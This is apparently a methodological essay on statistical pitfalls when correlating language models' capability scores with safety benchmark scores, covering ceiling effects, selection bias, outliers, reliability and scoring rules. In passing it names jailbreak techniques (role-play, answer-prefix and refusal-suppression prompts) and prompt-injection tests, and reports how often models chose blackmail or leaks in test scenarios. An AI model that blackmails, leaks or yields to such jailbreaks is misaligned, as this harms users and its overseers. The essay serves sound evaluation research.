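Wang and colleagues found a ceiling effect when they tested whether models complied with harmful requests. When they used a single jailbreak, a role-play prompt called AIM, 11 of the 22 models refused every request. When they averaged the results from three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. The correlation with AgentHarm safety, adjusted for capability, was +0.50 with AIM alone and +0.72 with the average.

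The ceiling probably explains only part of that difference. If resistance to jailbreaks is normally distributed and the test gives every model in the top half the same score, the Pearson correlation would fall by about 14%, from 0.72 to 0.62. If the ceiling covers 90% of the models, it would fall by about half. The choice of jailbreak may also matter. Within the set of three, the adjusted correlations were +0.44 for AIM, +0.62 for a prompt that dictates the start of the answer, and +0.70 for one that forbids the usual language of refusal. With 19 models, chance could account for much of this variation.

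The audit's check with XSTest, a test of refusals, had a similar ceiling. Models refused 83% to 100% of its unsafe prompts, so the capability-adjusted correlation of +0.24 with AgentHarm is weak evidence of how the two benchmarks are related. Refusal rates varied more on XSTest's harmless prompts, from 0% to 60%.

Ranking the models does not recover the lost information. Models with perfect scores remain tied, and the order of those just below them may depend on trivial differences, as on MoralChoice. Removing the models at the ceiling is also a poor remedy because it selects models by their safety scores and can change the slope as well as the correlation.

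A better solution is to combine easy and hard tests. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, fit a curve to each benchmark that relates a model's expected score to its underlying ability:

$$\text{expected score} = \Phi\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here θ is ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a is 1 and two models have abilities of 2 and 3. They would score 97.7% and 99.9% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, but 50% and 84% on a harder one with a difficulty of 2. The easy benchmark is still useful for separating weaker models, which may all score near zero on the hard one. Lin and Lin illustrate this with two mathematics tests, noting that some models score near zero on AIME and some score near the maximum on MATH-500.

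Researchers can also check whether a change in the correlations is a ceiling effect by using only items whose variance has changed little. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) measured how many independent patterns of success and failure there were in AI agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix 500 software issues. The number fell by 28% as average success rose from 25% to 66%, but the trend disappeared on the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%. At least part of the apparent convergence between agents therefore came from tasks that had become too easy.

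### Selection on both scores

A sample that favours models with a high combined score can create a negative correlation. Suppose nine models cover every combination of capability and safety scores of 40, 60 and 80, so the correlation between the two scores is zero. If a researcher keeps only the six models whose scores add up to at least 120, the correlation becomes −0.50, because any remaining model that scores 40 on capability must score 80 on safety.

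Real samples can have the same bias even if no one adds up the scores. Developers may release a mediocre model only if it is unusually safe, and researchers may choose models that are famous for either capability or safety.

For two standardised scores that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, selection on their sum gives

$$r' = \frac{v(1+r)-(1-r)}{v(1+r)+(1-r)}$$

where v is the variance of the sum in the selected sample divided by its variance in the full population. The formula follows from splitting the two scores into their sum and their difference, which are independent. Selection narrows the spread of the sum but leaves that of the difference unchanged.

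| Models kept, by combined score | Correlation if it is 0.50 in the population |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.04 |
| Top quarter | −0.16 |
| Top tenth | −0.33 |
| Top 4% | −0.44 |

Restriction on capability alone cannot produce this reversal. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, r′ always has the same sign as r.

### A correlation that changed sign

BenchScope contains a reversal of this kind between two capability benchmarks, MATH and the reasoning test MuSR. The Spearman correlation between their scores is about +0.5 across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.635 in a subset of 188 models (95% interval −0.714 to −0.540). Within that subset, it is −0.682 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.298 among the 50 larger ones.

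Sha and Zhao introduce the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined, and they name model size as the cause. If they are right, the correlation should be negative among models of similar size throughout the leaderboard. But after they adjusted for size, the correlation across the 3,502 models with known parameter counts was still +0.32. It was also positive in all seven subpopulations of the leaderboard that they checked, including groups of similarly sized models. Within the 188 models, adjusting for size only moved the correlation from −0.635 to −0.625. So size alone is a poor explanation, and Sha and Zhao acknowledge that selection or training style may also play a part.

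Size explains some of the other negative correlations in the subset. Adjusting for it moves the correlation between BBH and MATH from −0.21 to −0.02, but makes the one between MATH and the science test GPQA more negative, from −0.34 to −0.58.

Selection on both scores fits the MATH and MuSR result better. The 188 models are those with published scores for each subtask, and they over-represent well-known models. If they were the top 4% of the leaderboard by their combined score on the two tests, the formula would predict a correlation of about −0.44. This prediction has the right sign but is weaker than the observed correlation and lies outside its interval.

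The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is also evidence against strong selection on general ability. It is still 0.96 within the subset, whereas keeping only the top 4% of models by those two scores should lower it to about 0.73.

The most plausible explanation is that the subset mixes models with different strengths, such as models trained heavily on mathematics and models with better general reasoning. Comparing models that share a base model and were trained in similar ways would test this. Drawing random sets of 188 models from the full leaderboard, with the same mix of sizes as the subset, would show how unusual the subset is.

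Until someone does these checks, Sha and Zhao's practical advice seems too broad. They tell people choosing among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect a negative correlation between MATH and MuSR scores. The large models in their subset show this pattern, but the positive correlations in the wider leaderboard suggest that it doesn't hold for models of that size in general.

A similar problem affects their analysis of how benchmark scores vary among stronger and weaker models. They sorted the whole leaderboard by average score and examined 500 models at a time. A measure of the number of independent dimensions in the six benchmarks fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They attribute the fall to scores becoming more positively correlated.

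But sorting by average score also selects on a mixture of the six scores. If six scores with equal variance had the same sum in every model, their average correlation would be −0.2. The measure of dimensions ignores sign, so it cannot distinguish this effect from stronger positive correlations. For two standardised benchmarks it equals 2/(1 + r²), which is the same for r = 0.6 and r = −0.6. The correlations within each group of 500 would show which explanation is right.

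When the correlation between two capability benchmarks reverses, the meaning of the capability score can also change. Sha and Zhao show that the equally weighted average of two standardised benchmarks has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with each of them, where r is the correlation between the two. For MATH and MuSR, this is about 0.87 across the full leaderboard but only 0.42 in the subset. Principal component analysis would cause a bigger problem, because with only these two benchmarks and a negative correlation between them, the first component is their difference. A model could then raise its "capability" score by doing worse on one of the tests.

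## Unequal spread, curved relations and outlying models

The correction for restricted range relies on a straight-line relation between capability and safety, with scores equally spread around the line at every level of capability. Real scores may meet neither condition. Weak models may all behave alike on a safety test because they lack the skill to do anything else, while the behaviour of strong models depends on how their developers trained them. The scores then spread out more as capability rises. Statisticians call such uneven spread heteroscedasticity.

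### A fan-shaped scatter

Suppose that twelve models fall into four levels of capability.

| Capability | Safety scores | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49, 50, 51 | 50 |
| 40 | 50, 55, 60 | 55 |
| 60 | 45, 60, 75 | 60 |
| 80 | 35, 65, 95 | 65 |

Average safety rises by 5 points for every 20 points of capability across the whole range, a slope of 0.25. But the Pearson correlation is 0.65 among the six weaker models and 0.13 among the six stronger ones. Both halves cover the same distance on the capability axis, so restricted range doesn't explain the difference. The correlation across all twelve models is 0.37, which combines the two halves and describes neither. A buyer who predicts safety from the fitted line will be within a point at a capability of 20 but could be off by 30 points at 80.

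The audit by Wang and colleagues found that among capable models, those scoring above 0.4 on a scale where the average model scores about zero, the share of decisions that avoided blackmail or leaks ranged from 1% to 100%. This is consistent with a spread that widens as capability rises, but it doesn't establish that weaker models vary less. Mistral-Large, which is in the lower half of the audit's main comparison on GPQA, avoided blackmail or leaks in only 15% of decisions, so low scores are not confined to capable models. For jailbreak resistance, the audit gives a narrower range of 0.45 to 0.99 among the capable models, but it also lists DeepSeek-V3 with a capability score of about 0.8 and a jailbreak score of 0.37, which is outside that range.

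On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks with several steps, safety scores instead vary more among the less capable models. The audit's table lists AgentHarm safety scores and developer-reported GPQA scores for 18 models. Among the nine models with the lowest GPQA scores, safety ranges from 0.24 to 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Among the other nine, it ranges from 0.39 to 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Three of the four models with low safety scores in the weaker half are from Mistral, so the wide spread may mostly reflect one developer's approach to safety. Capability alone doesn't determine whether the spread widens or narrows as models improve, so researchers have to check this for each benchmark.

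### Safety training or chance

Uneven spread can come from real differences between models or from the limited number of test items. If a model gives a safe answer with probability p on each of k independent items, chance alone gives its percentage score a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

On a 100-item safety benchmark, the standard error is 5 points for a model that is safe half the time and 2.2 points for one that is safe 95% of the time. Chance alone can therefore produce a fan-shaped scatter plot. If weak models all had a true score of 95% and strong models all had a true score of 50%, the strong models' measured scores would be more than twice as spread out.

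Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance leaves the variance due to real differences between models. Suppose that strong models average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that weak models average 95% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Removing the noise leaves standard deviations of about √(20² − 5²) = 19.4 points for the strong models and √(3² − 2.2²) = 2.1 points for the weak ones, so nearly all of the difference in spread between the two groups is real.

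In the audit, each model made 100 decisions about blackmail or leaks. The standard error was 4 points for the median model and never more than 5, while the standard deviation between models was 26 points. Sampling error therefore accounts for at most 5²/26², or about 4%, of the variance between models, and cannot explain why some capable models scored near zero and others near 100%. But the 100 decisions came from 25 runs of each of four scenario set-ups, and new scenarios could move the scores by more than the standard error suggests.

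Real differences in safety scores between models with the same capability score may come from different safety training. They may also come from differences in skills that the audit's capability score misses, such as planning, because that score covers only MMLU and GPQA.

### How uneven spread changes the confidence interval

Fisher's formula gives the wrong confidence interval for a fan. When x and y are standardised capability and safety scores, r is approximately the average of the products xy. If the true correlation is zero, these products have a mean of zero and a variance of E[x²y²], where E denotes the average over the population of models. An average of n independent products then has the variance

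$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{E[x^2y^2]}{n}$$

If safety is independent of capability, E[x²y²] is 1 and the usual variance of about 1/n is correct. But two scores can be uncorrelated even when the spread of one depends on the other. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of tests based on shuffling data, points out that E[x²y²] can then take any value from zero to infinity.

The next table shows the effect for 24 models in two groups. Models within each group have the same capability, and the two groups have the same average safety score, but the strong group's safety scores have three times the standard deviation of the weak group's.

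| Strong models | Weak models | E[x²y²] | Standard deviation of r | False positives in a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 2.33 | 0.31 | 20% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 18 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.3% |

The same fan-shaped spread makes the usual interval much too narrow in the top row, where strong models are rare, and too wide in the bottom row, where weak models are rare. The rare models are far from the average capability, so they have a large influence on r. Their safety scores are the most variable when they are strong models and the least variable when they are weak ones.

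For many real samples, the error is likely to be small. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models. If the standard deviation of safety scores were three times as large in the stronger half of those models as in the weaker half, E[x²y²] would be about 0.88, and the usual standard error for Pearson's r would be only 7% too large. For AgentHarm and GPQA in the audit's 18 models, the estimate is 1.11, which makes the usual standard error about 5% too small. Both errors matter less than having few models or having similar models from the same family. The largest errors arise when a few models have extreme capability scores and their safety scores also vary the most.

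### Thresholds, U-shapes and flattening scores

A correlation can also mislead when the average relation is not a straight line. Safety may change abruptly at a threshold, for instance when models become capable enough to understand an attacker's instructions. Suppose eight models have capability scores from 10 to 80 in steps of 10, and the four least capable score 20 on safety while the other four score 80. The correlation is 0.87, even though safety scores do not change with capability within either group.

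A U-shaped relation can produce a correlation of zero. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Weak models could therefore score well because they are incompetent, and strong models because of good safety training, while models in between score worst. For example, seven models evenly spaced in capability, with safety scores of 95, 70, 55, 50, 55, 70 and 95, would have Pearson and Spearman correlations of zero. The Spearman correlation would be −1 among the four weakest models and +1 among the four strongest.

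Percentage scores also flatten as they approach 0% or 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, uses an S-shaped curve much like Lin and Lin's:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets the steepness. With α = 1 and D = 0, models with capabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Pearson's r between capability and score is 0.91, even though capability completely determines the score. The curve was developed for tests of ability, and safety scores may not follow it.

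Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the models, so it can handle curves that only rise or only fall. It is exactly 1 for these six models. It cannot detect a U-shape, and it doesn't correct for a fan-shaped spread. For the twelve models in the fan-shaped example, ρ is 0.59 in the weaker half, 0.10 in the stronger half and 0.32 overall, much the same pattern as Pearson's r.

Ranking the scores doesn't make the usual significance tests reliable either. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, simulated pairs of scores that were related but had a true correlation of zero. In their most extreme case, half of the points followed a rising line and half a falling one, forming an X. Model samples could look like this if greater capability made some developers' models safer and others' less safe. Ordinary one-sided tests of ρ at the 5% level gave false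 positives about 9% or 10% of the time, and increasing the sample from 10 to 200 didn't help. For points spread evenly around a circle, the same tests were far too cautious, with 1.2% false positives in samples of 10 and even fewer in larger ones.

### Plots and transformations

A scatterplot is the simplest way to find a fan, a curve or an isolated model, and it works with any number of models. It is most useful if it labels the models, marks their developers and shows the standard error of each score. But people easily see patterns in random scatter, particularly with only a dozen points. If a sample has 13 models in each half and the scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of one half must be at least about 1.8 times that of the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

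For scores that flatten near 0% and 100%, researchers can use the logit transformation:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit transformation stretches the ends of the scale and turns the S-shaped curve back into a straight line. In the six-model example, it converts the scores into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It works with any number of models but requires enough test items, because it also stretches the noise. With 100 items, the standard error of the logit is 0.20 at a score of 50% and 0.46 at 95%. Logits are therefore noisiest near the ends of the scale, where percentage scores are least noisy.

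Perfect scores are a problem because the logit of 100% is infinite. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each model's results. A perfect model then has a logit of 5.3 on a test with 100 items and 7.6 on one with 1,000, so its position depends partly on the length of the test. The logit also doesn't straighten a U-shaped relation or remove a fan-shaped spread that comes from real differences in safety training.

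### Robust standard errors

Under heteroscedasticity, the ordinary fitted slope is still correct on average, but its standard error is not. The ordinary formula assumes that every model's safety score is equally variable. A robust standard error uses each model's own residual, e, which is the vertical distance from its safety score to the fitted line:

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 e_i^2}}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

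The basic heteroskedasticity-robust standard error, HC0, gives more weight to large residuals when they belong to models with unusually high or low capability. *From Replications to Revelations* (2024) reports that HC0 can be severely biased in small samples. A model with extreme capability pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its residual is too small.

A version called HC3 corrects for this by dividing each residual by 1 − h, where h is the model's leverage, a measure of how strongly it can pull the line. The result is the error the line would make in predicting that model's score if researchers fitted it only to the other models. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression textbook, notes that Long and Ervin recommended HC3 on the basis of simulations. For the twelve models in the fan, the ordinary standard error of the slope is 0.20, HC0 gives 0.22 and HC3 gives 0.28.

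HC3 is a sensible choice for a few dozen models, but no fixed number of models makes it reliable, because one extreme model can dominate the estimate. *A Beta-Based Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator* (2026), which proposes a newer correction, warns that strong leverage in small or moderate samples can make standard errors and tests erratic. HC3 and similar standard errors also treat the models as independent, so they don't account for similarities within model families.

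### Studentised permutation tests

An ordinary permutation test shuffles the safety scores among the models many times and counts how often a shuffled sample has a correlation as large as the real one. Shuffling removes every connection between the two scores, including any effect of capability on the spread of safety scores. The test therefore compares the real correlation with the correlations expected if E[x²y²] were 1.

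A studentised test divides each correlation by an estimate of its own standard error. For a positive Spearman correlation, the procedure is:

1. Rank the models on capability and on safety, and calculate ρ.
2. Standardise the ranks and calculate the average of x²y² across the models.
3. Divide ρ by the square root of that average.
4. Shuffle the safety ranks and repeat the first three steps, many times.
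5. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles whose result exceeds the real one.

In simulations by Yu and Hutson, this test kept false positives close to 5% in every case, including the X-shaped one, where the rate was 5.7% with only 10 data points. A simpler test that uses the same standard error but assumes a normal distribution instead of shuffling gave 14% with 10 points and 6.6% with 50. The studentised test is therefore suitable for the small samples common in benchmark research. However, it tests only for a correlation of zero, and shuffling models individually assumes they are unrelated.

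The choice of test can change a conclusion. In 18 tumour samples from breast-cancer patients, the activity of two genes had a Spearman correlation of 0.41. An ordinary permutation test gave a p-value of 0.033, compared with 0.081 for the studentised test. About 1,200 samples from the wider group of patients showed no sign of a positive correlation. This supports the studentised test's more cautious result, although the larger group isn't a perfect check because the 18 samples came from one type of cancer.

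### Quantile regression

Quantile regression can describe the spread itself. An ordinary regression line follows average safety at each level of capability, whereas a 10th-percentile line has about 10% of models below it. To find that line, the method multiplies each model's vertical distance from a candidate line by 0.9 if the model is below it and by 0.1 if the model is above it, then chooses the line with the lowest total. When safety scores fan out as capability increases, the 90th-percentile line rises more steeply than the 10th-percentile line, which may even fall. In the twelve-model example, the lowest safety score drops from 49 at the lowest capability level to 35 at the highest, while the highest safety score rises from 51 to 95.

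*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses percentile curves to relate benchmark scores to training compute. One of them is an S-shaped curve that cannot fall as compute increases. That restriction is reasonable for capability but would be a mistake for safety, because it would rule out a decline among the least safe models before anyone looked at the data.

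Quantile regression needs far more models than the other methods. If scores are normally distributed, estimating a 10th percentile takes about three times as many models as estimating an average with the same precision. With 26 models, at most two can be below a 10th-percentile line, so one or two unusual models largely determine its position. Having ten below the line takes about 100 models. Most safety studies have too few models to support more than a median line, and a plot is a better way to show the extremes.

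### Leverage

A single model can have a large effect on a correlation if its capability is far from the average. Its leverage is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

where x is capability and n is the number of models. For a straight line, leverage always averages 2/n.

Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the weakest of the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, accounts for a quarter of the variance in capability scores. Its leverage is therefore 1/26 + 0.25 = 0.29, compared with an average of 0.08. If its safety score rose by 10 points, the fitted line at its capability score would rise by 2.9 points. It is the only model with more than twice the average leverage, a common threshold for examining a data point more closely. The strongest model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, has a leverage of 0.14.

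Leverage depends only on capability scores, so it measures a model's potential to affect the fitted line rather than its actual effect. If Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat lies on the trend of the other 25 models, removing it will hardly change the slope. If it is 10 points off the line fitted to all 26 models, it would be 14 points off a line fitted without it. Replacing the scores with ranks reduces its leverage to 0.15, the same as the strongest model's.

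### A correlation made by one model

Suppose nine models have capability and safety scores of 40, 50 or 60, with one model for each combination. The correlation is zero. Adding a tenth model that scores 100 on both raises Pearson's r to 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.95 by Fisher's formula. This apparently solid evidence that capable models are safer comes entirely from the tenth model, which has a leverage of 0.81. The Spearman correlation is 0.29, because ranking ignores how far the tenth model is from the others.

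Deleting one model at a time reveals the problem, because the correlation falls to zero when the tenth model is left out. A bootstrap would also reveal it. About 35% of the resamples would leave out the tenth model and have correlations scattered around zero, while most of the others would have high correlations. A histogram of these correlations could have two peaks, which a single confidence interval would not show.

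In the audit, no single model accounted for the correlations between capability and safety across the enlarged sample of 40 models. Capability had a correlation of −0.16 with avoiding blackmail or leaks, which ranged from −0.25 to −0.12 when each model was left out in turn. Its correlation with jailbreak resistance was +0.34 and ranged from +0.30 to +0.39 in the same test.

Deleting one model at a time can miss outliers that occur together. If an eleventh model also scored 100 on both tests, the correlation would be 0.87, and deleting either of the two extreme models would still leave 0.79. Such pairs can easily occur when a developer releases two similar versions of its best model, which is another reason to delete whole families as well as single models.

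### Robust correlations

Robust correlations reduce the influence of outliers automatically. *Robust Correlation Analyses* (Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet, 2013) provides software for two of them. The percentage-bend correlation limits the influence of extreme scores on either variable. The skipped correlation removes points that are far from the main cloud when both scores are considered together, and adjusts the significance test for their removal. Pernet and colleagues argue that these methods estimate the true association better than Pearson's r when there are outliers.

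Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees (2012), in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, had earlier criticised the skipped correlation for missing real relationships and producing too many false positives. They also objected that a purely statistical rule ignores the scientific context that determines what counts as an outlier. The two groups disagree about how well the method performs, but the point about context is persuasive for AI models. In the ten-model example, a skipped correlation would probably remove the tenth model and report zero. That describes the other nine fairly but not models with capability scores above 60, and no formula can make up for having only one such model in the data.

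### When to leave out a model

A model's distance from the trend isn't a good reason to remove it, because a capable model with an unusual safety score may be the best evidence in the sample that safety and capability can be separated. In the audit's original sample, more capable models tended to blackmail or leak more often, but o3-mini, a capable model, almost never did. Dropping it as an outlier would probably strengthen the negative correlation between capability and safety.

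Researchers can justifiably exclude a model when the measurement has failed or the model doesn't belong to the population the claim covers. Wang and colleagues left MiniMax-M3 out of the analysis of blackmail and leaks because its outputs were truncated, but kept it in the jailbreak analysis, where its results were usable. They excluded models on technical grounds, regardless of whether the scores supported their expectations. For the last stage of the enlarged sample, they wrote down the exclusion rules before collecting the new results.

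Even technical exclusions can be related to capability. On InjecAgent, the test of hidden instructions, the share of valid outputs correlated with capability at +0.55, so discarding invalid outputs removes more data from weak models. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid outputs on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. Plotting this range and calculating the correlation at both ends keeps the model in the sample and shows how uncertain its score is.

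## Measurement noise and overlap between the two scores

A model's measured score differs from the score a perfect test would give it. If the errors on a capability test and a safety test are random and unrelated, they pull the correlation between the two scores towards zero. If the tests share a source of error, or if the safety test's scoring rule rewards capability directly, the correlation can be high for reasons unrelated to the property the safety test is meant to measure.

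### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose that each measured score is a true score plus a random error. Errors that are unrelated to each other and to the true scores spread out both sets of scores, but on average they don't change how the two vary together. The numerator of r stays the same while its denominator grows. The result, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, is

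$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the two tests. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that isn't noise, and statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation.

Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting a test's questions in half and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. Half a test is noisier than the whole, so they adjust the correlation for test length. Doubling a test multiplies the variance of the true scores by four but the variance of the errors by only two. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the whole test is therefore 4h/(4h + 2(1 − h)), which simplifies to 2h/(1 + h), the Spearman–Brown formula.

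For each test with many items, Wang and colleagues averaged 50 random splits and found a reliability of 0.96 or more. For the test of avoiding blackmail or leaks, they had results only by scenario, so they correlated the blackmail half with the leaking half. The correlation was 0.54, which gives a reliability of 1.08/1.54, or 0.70. The table shows how reliability affects a correlation with capability, using MMLU's reliability of 0.96 for the capability score.

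| Safety test | Reliability | √(R_x R_y) | Expected r if the true correlation is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| AgentHarm | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaks | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Dividing an observed correlation by the same factor gives an estimate of the true correlation. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.44 across the original 21 models, so the corrected value is −0.44/0.82, or −0.54. The correction adds no evidence, because it also widens the confidence interval. The interval of −0.85 to +0.09 becomes −1.04 to +0.11, and its lower end is impossible because no correlation can be below −1. The formula is also only approximate for rank correlations.

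Reliability depends on the models as well as the test. If the noise stays the same while the standard deviation of the scores falls to a fraction u of its original value, reliability falls from R to 1 − (1 − R)/u². For the top eight chat models in Ren and colleagues' study, u is 0.35, so a capability score with a reliability of 0.96 across all 26 models would have a reliability of 0.67 among those eight. Researchers therefore shouldn't use a reliability from a wide sample to correct a correlation from a narrow one. Controlling for a noisy capability score also removes too little of capability's influence.

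### Questions, repeated runs and judges

A reliability of 0.96 from random halves means another set of similar questions would rank the models in nearly the same order. The reliability of 0.70 for blackmail and leaks measures agreement between two kinds of misbehaviour. If each half contains 50 of a model's 100 decisions, chance explains less than a tenth of the variance in each half's scores. The halves probably disagree mainly because some models avoid one kind of misbehaviour but not the other.

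The right correction therefore depends on the claim. For a claim about these particular scenarios, sampling noise accounts for at most 4% of the variance between models, and the corrected correlation is about −0.46. The larger figure of −0.54 applies to a general tendency that both scenarios reflect, which does not exist if blackmail and leaking are separate tendencies.

A model's score may also change when researchers repeat a test. Comparing random halves of a test captures the randomness that affects each answer separately, but it misses anything that affects a whole run, such as a provider sending requests to a different version of the model, because this shifts the scores on both halves together. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and could not fix which version the provider served, so they could not measure this noise. They also had no estimate of reliability for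 τ²-bench, their measure of success at ordinary tasks, because each model had only one run with a simulated customer. Random noise in that run would make the correlation of +0.60 between capability and task success too low on average. *PropensityBench*, by contrast, had three runs, and its scores barely changed between them.

When a language model grades the answers, its judgments are another source of error. Wang and colleagues had a second model regrade two of their tests, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.97 for blackmail and leaks and 0.98 for jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, the refusal rate as judged by Gemini correlated with the official safety score at only 0.69. But this is not a clean comparison of judges, because the official score measures how much of a harmful task a model completes rather than whether it refuses.

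Two judges can agree closely and still make the same mistake, such as treating a fluent but useless answer as harmful help. Comparing split halves of a benchmark also doesn't reveal errors that affect all the questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. A contaminated model would score too high on both halves, so the test would still look reliable.

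If two tests share some of their random error, the attenuation formula gains a second term:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y} + r_{\text{error}}\sqrt{(1-R_x)(1-R_y)}$$

Two unrelated tests with reliabilities of 0.80 and errors that correlate at 0.5 would have an observed correlation of 0.10. With reliabilities of 0.96, the observed correlation would be only 0.02. Shared random error is therefore a small problem for reliable tests. A consistent bias can distort the correlation more, because it is included in the true score in a split-half analysis.

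### Accuracy inside a calibration score

The Brier score shows how a scoring rule can build in a correlation with capability. Suppose that a model is correct on a share a of the questions that it answers with confidence c. Its squared error is (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong, so its average squared error on those questions is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The Brier score is the average of (c − a)² + a(1 − a) over all levels of confidence, and lower is better. The term (c − a)² is the squared calibration error, which is zero when a model that claims 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. The other term, a(1 − a), is called refinement. It is small when nearly all the answers at a given confidence are right, or nearly all are wrong. Refinement can make up most of the total, as in the following example of two hypothetical models.

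| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and well calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong and overconfident | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. Root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the calibration term, has a 20.1% correlation. Both measures are reversed so that higher is better. The correlations for the Brier score and calibration error are 98.6% and 2.5% for base models, and 98.5% and 15.2% for image classifiers on ImageNet.

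With 26 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.201 runs from −0.21 to 0.55, so calibration error could still be moderately correlated with accuracy. The difference between the two measures' correlations with accuracy is much more certain, at about five standard errors on Fisher's scale. Noise in the calibration error is unlikely to explain this difference, because its reliability would have to be about 0.06 to shrink a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.20.

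Ren and colleagues use the split to explain their result, but it doesn't break down their Brier scores exactly because it considers only the confidence in the chosen answer, while their score averages over all the answer options. They recommend root-mean-square calibration error instead of the Brier score. This is reasonable for comparing models' calibration, but it discards useful information. A model with 60% accuracy that assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are more likely to be correct. If the same model were 95% confident on half the questions and 25% confident on the rest, and its accuracy matched its confidence in each half, its refinement term would fall from 0.24 to 0.12 with no change in overall accuracy.

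### Four ways to score R-Judge

R-Judge asks models to label 571 records of agents' actions, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 harmless. Its official score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

where TP is the number of unsafe records that a model catches, FP the number of harmless records that it wrongly flags, and FN the number of unsafe records that it misses. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all 301 unsafe records and wrongly flags all 270 harmless ones. Its F1 is 602/872, or 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could distinguish unsafe from harmless records to some extent.

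Models that behave in opposite ways can also have almost the same F1. Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly every unsafe record but wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless records but caught little more than half of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702.

The correlation with capability across 20 models depends on which errors the score counts.

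| R-Judge score | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Score for always answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Catching unsafe records with few false alarms | +0.76 | +0.62 | 0.690 |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of recall and specificity | +0.71 | +0.49 | 0.50 |
| Recall | Catching unsafe records | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1 |
| Specificity | Clearing harmless records | +0.16 | +0.07 | 0 |

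Balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU more strongly than recall or specificity, the two scores it averages, probably because a model that flags more records gains recall and loses specificity. Averaging the two cancels much of the effect of how readily a model flags records, so balanced accuracy better reflects how well it tells them apart, which takes reading and reasoning. The low correlation between specificity and MMLU therefore doesn't show that specificity measures a separate safety skill, since a model that never flagged a record would have perfect specificity.

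### Invalid outputs

A scoring rule must also specify how to count invalid outputs, which are answers the scorer cannot use. On InjecAgent, less capable models give more of them, so this choice affects the correlation between capability and safety. The audit reports each model's score under three rules. The correlations below are between those scores and the GPQA results that developers reported for 18 of the models.

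| Treatment of invalid outputs | Correlation between InjecAgent safety and GPQA |
|---|---|
| Count them as successful attacks | +0.56 |
| Leave them out | +0.30 |
| Count them as safe | +0.23 |

With 18 models, only the correlation of +0.56 would be statistically significant. The models' answers are the same in every row, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion just by changing a rule that seems like a technical detail.

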